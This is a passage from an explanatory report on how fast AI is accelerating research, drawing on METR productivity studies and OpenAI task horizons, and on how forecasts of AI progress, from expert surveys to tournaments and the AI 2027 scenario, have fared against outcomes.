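| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% time saving means working about 1.2 times as fast, which is much less than the gains people report. Both results from the second experiment are consistent with no effect.

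METR considers the new data unreliable, though, and thinks it probably understates the benefit. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who stayed, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

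An experiment can completely miss a large gain from AI if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but only 2 hours each with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, so AI makes the developer about 1.8 times as fast. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the experiment will show no benefit.

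People who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR plans to change the study's design. One alternative is to give everyone a fixed set of tasks, which would stop people from holding back the ones where AI helps most. But the assigned tasks might be less like the work people would choose themselves.

The second experiment fits METR's account of Anthropic better than it first appears to. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, when most open-source developers still seemed to be getting modest gains. If AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, its contribution must have grown quickly over the following year. The experiment ended too early to confirm that growth.

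### The evidence from OpenAI

Naam's objection can't be dismissed as based on old data, because he uses OpenAI's internal figures through October 2026, the same month as METR's conclusion. OpenAI first published monthly success rates for January to July, then extended the series in November with a revised method. Naam's 16-minute horizon at 80% success comes from these figures, and it grew much more slowly than the benchmark trends predicted.

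This measures what agents complete by themselves on ordinary research tasks, whereas METR estimated how fast a whole company was progressing. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them. An assistant that can only handle short tasks can still save a lot of time. Suppose a researcher divides an eight-hour day's work into 30 tasks of 16 minutes each and gives them all to an agent that gets 80% right. Checking each task takes three minutes, or an hour and a half in total, and redoing the six failures by hand takes about another hour and a half. The researcher finishes in a little over three hours, about 2.6 times as fast as without the agent.

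A tenfold uplift is harder to reconcile with a 16-minute horizon. Even if checking took no time, redoing the failures would limit this researcher to a fivefold gain. The limit would be higher if agents could correct their mistakes on a second attempt, and researchers might also choose tasks that suit AI better. But if Anthropic's agents were no more reliable than OpenAI's, the Slack polls would look exaggerated, and an overall acceleration nearer the bottom of METR's range would look more likely.

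Anthropic's unreleased models may well be more reliable than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using. Naam can't check because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. He calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its threshold. Success rates on ordinary research tasks of different lengths would be especially useful, because they would show whether the models that raised AECI so quickly had also improved at work that no benchmark covers.

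## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI in a way everyone accepts. But the same people and methods have also produced forecasts about games, exams, benchmarks and revenue, and many of those can now be checked. The famous errors of AI's first decades were overestimates of progress, while most of the errors since 2022 have been underestimates.

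### Sixty years of "twenty years away"

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts and of people whose predictions had already failed. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar pattern called Platt's Law, in which forecasters always put AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is near enough to interest listeners and far enough away that the forecaster will probably have retired by then. If people choose dates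 this way, the dates contain almost no information about AI.

These were individuals' predictions, though, and people remember the bold ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, the first from 1972. Each survey's combined forecast was for a date after 2030, so it is too early to say that the surveys were too optimistic.

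Alexander also tested whether predicted dates recede as time passes. Researchers answered the same questions about 32 AI milestones in 2016 and 2022. Under Platt's Law, their predicted dates should have become six years later between the surveys. If the researchers were consistent and had learned nothing new, the dates should have stayed the same. The median date became three years later.

The headline date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has recently moved much faster in the opposite direction. Portfolio gives the 50% dates from the four rounds of the AI Impacts survey as 2061, 2059, 2047 and 2042. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in late 2024, a drop of 27 years in about eight. This drop is hard to explain as a habit of naming dates that are comfortably far off. It also suggests that the earlier dates were too late, at least by the respondents' later judgment.

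### How the surveyed experts did on milestones

Alexander graded the milestone forecasts in 2023 with the help of judges. The table shows some of the median dates and the results at that time.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Result by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Reached in 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | Reached in 2021 |
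| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached in 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | Reached in 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not reached |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not reached |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 experts' forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. He calls this accuracy "mind-boggling", but the result depends on which version of the experts' answers one uses. Grace and colleagues combined two wordings of each question, and their published date for the history essay is 2026 instead of 2023. On their figures, seven of the milestones that Alexander counts as reached came more than a year before the forecast date, and four others were past their forecast date but still unmet when he wrote.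 Overall, the experts seem to have slightly underestimated progress.

The 2022 experts did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they had predicted, and none came on time or late. This is partly because the forecasts were graded in 2023 and none of the median dates was before 2024, so a milestone could only be early or not yet due. The number of surprisingly early milestones is a fairer test. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did, while well-calibrated forecasters should have had about three such surprises at most among the 32 milestones.

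AI had already reached some of those milestones. The experts predicted that AI would master poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had done it in 2019, three years before the survey. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had placed four to ten years away. They also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

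Mathematics has produced the largest errors. In 2016, researchers expected it to be about 43 years before AI could routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. According to VentureBeat, respondents to the 2023 survey expected this in 22 years, and expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million award, in 27 years. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 2024 respondents moved the second date later, to about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Full validation could take years, so the forecasts have not yet been proven wrong, but Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

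### Forecasting tournaments

Most of the surveyed researchers had no training in forecasting. Tournaments compare experts like them with trained forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. One result proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but this one favors the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by almost four to one.

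The Institute has since set up a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and later compared its forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
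| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

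The FrontierMath comparison is slightly uneven because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026, after the panel made its forecasts. Faulty problems could hold a score down, but they can't explain why AI nearly reached 97% in 2026, when Todd had forecast that score for 2030.

Todd explains his errors by saying that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is much like the correction Kahneman and Tversky recommended, which moves a forecast toward the average of past cases. It usually keeps forecasters from overreacting to a lucky streak. Here the faster progress continued, so the correction made his forecasts too low.

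His second mistake was thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. While a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it. Suppose a model scores 2% and the score doubles every six months. After two years it is 32%, but someone who expected two more points every six months would have predicted 10%.

### Who came closest

Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. Portfolio finds that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

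AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable to famous forecasters. Of five settled predictions, it counts one hit, the Olympiad medal. The misses include forecasts by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and by Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code. Five hand-picked predictions are far too few to establish a success rate. Unlike Todd, the ledger also scores whether an event happened by the predicted date, not how far off the forecast was. If a company leader predicts six months and the event takes 15, the ledger records a miss. Someone who predicted ten years was much further off, but nobody will score that forecast until the ten years are up.

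Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem with yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who strongly expects an event by 7 July gets a terrible score if it happens on 14 July. Zhang and colleagues prefer to ask forecasters for several dates or probabilities and fit a curve through them, which gives partial credit for being close.

The *AI 2027* scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, has held up well on this kind of measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 80%, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen after 25. The scenario's revenue forecast for September 2026 was too low. It put the largest AI company at $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The authors graded their own work, but Todd, who is not one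 of them, also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

The superforecasters' record suggests that habits learned on geopolitics, where most years resemble the last, work badly when the quantity being forecast grows several-fold a year. It doesn't show that base rates fail, because growth rates are base rates too. Most of these questions depended on whether the fast growth since 2024 would continue. It did, so people who expected this were right about many benchmarks at once, just as they would have been wrong about many if it had stopped. The ranking is therefore based on something closer to one observation than to the dozens of questions on the panel.

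Some forecasts that could distinguish the groups have not resolved yet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether the six years of progress from 2018 to 2024 would soon be compressed into two. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Such compression would require AI to improve three times as fast as it did in that period, the top of the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic.

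### Where caution was right

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that no large effects have appeared. People who reasoned from the history of electricity or the personal computer would have got this right, even if they had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. It was also an easier forecast, because national output rarely changes much in 18 months.

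A forecasting tournament needs questions with clear answers, which benchmarks provide, but the abilities that are easiest to check are also among those that have improved fastest. The 2016 survey included a question about robots that fold laundry, but there is no good measure of whether AI has become a wiser manager. Forecasters who expected slow progress on abilities that are hard to measure may have been right without getting credit.

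In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on thousands of text-based tasks drawn from real occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the share of output that met a standard of "minimally sufficient quality" rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will meet that standard 88–97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. This progress is fast, but much slower than on FrontierMath.

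### How wording changes the answer

Forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor have been far apart since the first AI Impacts survey in 2016, when respondents predicted waits of 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation. Alexander points out that the automation question followed a series of questions about particular occupations. Respondents who have just pictured a robot surgeon may find it harder to imagine machines doing everything than those asked about "every task" in the abstract.

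He compares this with a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve. People who have no settled opinion make one up on the spot, and the wording influences it. Most of the surveyed researchers work on narrower problems, such as finding a new method for computer vision, and may never have thought carefully about when machines will do every job.

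People also give later forecasts when asked for probabilities instead of dates. In the 2023 survey, the expected wait was 34 years with the probability wording and 17 with the date wording. Using only one of them would have changed the survey's headline date from 2047 to about 2057 or 2040. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people asked for dates expected HLMI 57% sooner than those asked for probabilities.

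The definition of human-level AI seems to affect forecasts less than it should. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The combined forecast was 2060. The 2016 respondents had a harder definition, which required machines to be better and cheaper at every task, but their combined forecast, calculated the same way, was 2058. Researchers can't have been paying close attention to the definition if they gave the easier target a slightly later date.

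Even the people who write and answer forecasting questions can misread them. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that its experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. But the experts were asked which of three scenarios would best match reality. Someone could think the rapid scenario was very unlikely to happen in full but still expect it to be closer to reality than the other two. One of the forecasters later admitted misunderstanding the question.

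### Forecasts as they stood in late 2026

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert forecasts have moved from mid-century toward the near term over the past five years, and prediction markets and models based on computing power now center on the 2030s. The forecasts below still differ by decades.

AI Impacts published its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The dates for Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are from July 2026.

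Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. 22% said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Alexander's own forecast comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Even chance by | Condition |
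|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Experts on the Institute's panel | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
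| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes several tests, including a college entrance exam and a video game | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Harder tests, including expert questions and assembling a model | October 2032 | None |
| Researchers polled by Cybernews | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 | None |
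| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | None |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would keep the AI in preference to all its human researchers | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The Institute's dates assume that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100, which makes the dates earlier than they would be without that condition. Its experts gave the condition a median 80% chance of being met. If that is right, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, some time after 2050. However, the Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

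AI forecasts on Metaculus have changed a lot. Alexander describes how the forecast date for the site's easier question fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, then fell sharply in spring 2022. He also cites a comparison with Laplace's rule of succession, the formula that Davidson adapted for AGI. Metaculus beat the rule on AI questions, but by less than on all questions (a score difference of 0.88 instead of 1.25). So its users know something about AI beyond what simple counting provides, but perhaps less than they know about other subjects.

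Definitions explain only part of the disagreement between the Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project. The project also forecasts "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a definition at least as demanding as the Institute's. In November, the project's forecasters gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the two groups still disagree by more than twenty years.

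### The AI Futures Project's return to 2027

The project had moved its dates several times before November. The table shows the dates by which two of its forecasters thought the automated coder had an even chance of arriving.

| Forecast published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

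Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the first move in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They included newer models and METR's enlarged set of tasks, and lowered their estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also made a judgment about how much progress was still needed. He lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

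By August they preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In their simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2x, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04x, which he considers roughly the lowest possible value, it would take about 44 months, until spring 2030. The dates are only about two years apart because exponential growth quickly makes up for a low start, provided it continues.

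The uncertainty around the medians is large. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive forecast of the group, had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder, in 2027.

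| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about research keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each automation level keeps shifting | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
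| The project's full model, limited to simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods use data from one company, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity. The full model also throws out simulations that don't match METR's figure, so its result depends on that figure being correct. Someone who fully trusted the August model should have been harder to persuade, because they would have started with only a 4% chance that the speed-up was at least 1.7x. To raise that chance to 50%, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it was smaller. If it was only five times as likely, the chance would rise to 17%. Nobody should trust a model that completely, and in their post Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with it but reached no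 firm conclusion. But METR itself said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3x, and at that pace the case for 2027 is much weaker.

The forecast's deadline is close enough that it can be checked soon. But the forecast applies only if companies don't slow down, and the same post calls for an industry-wide pause. If companies do slow down and there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, the forecast will not have been tested.
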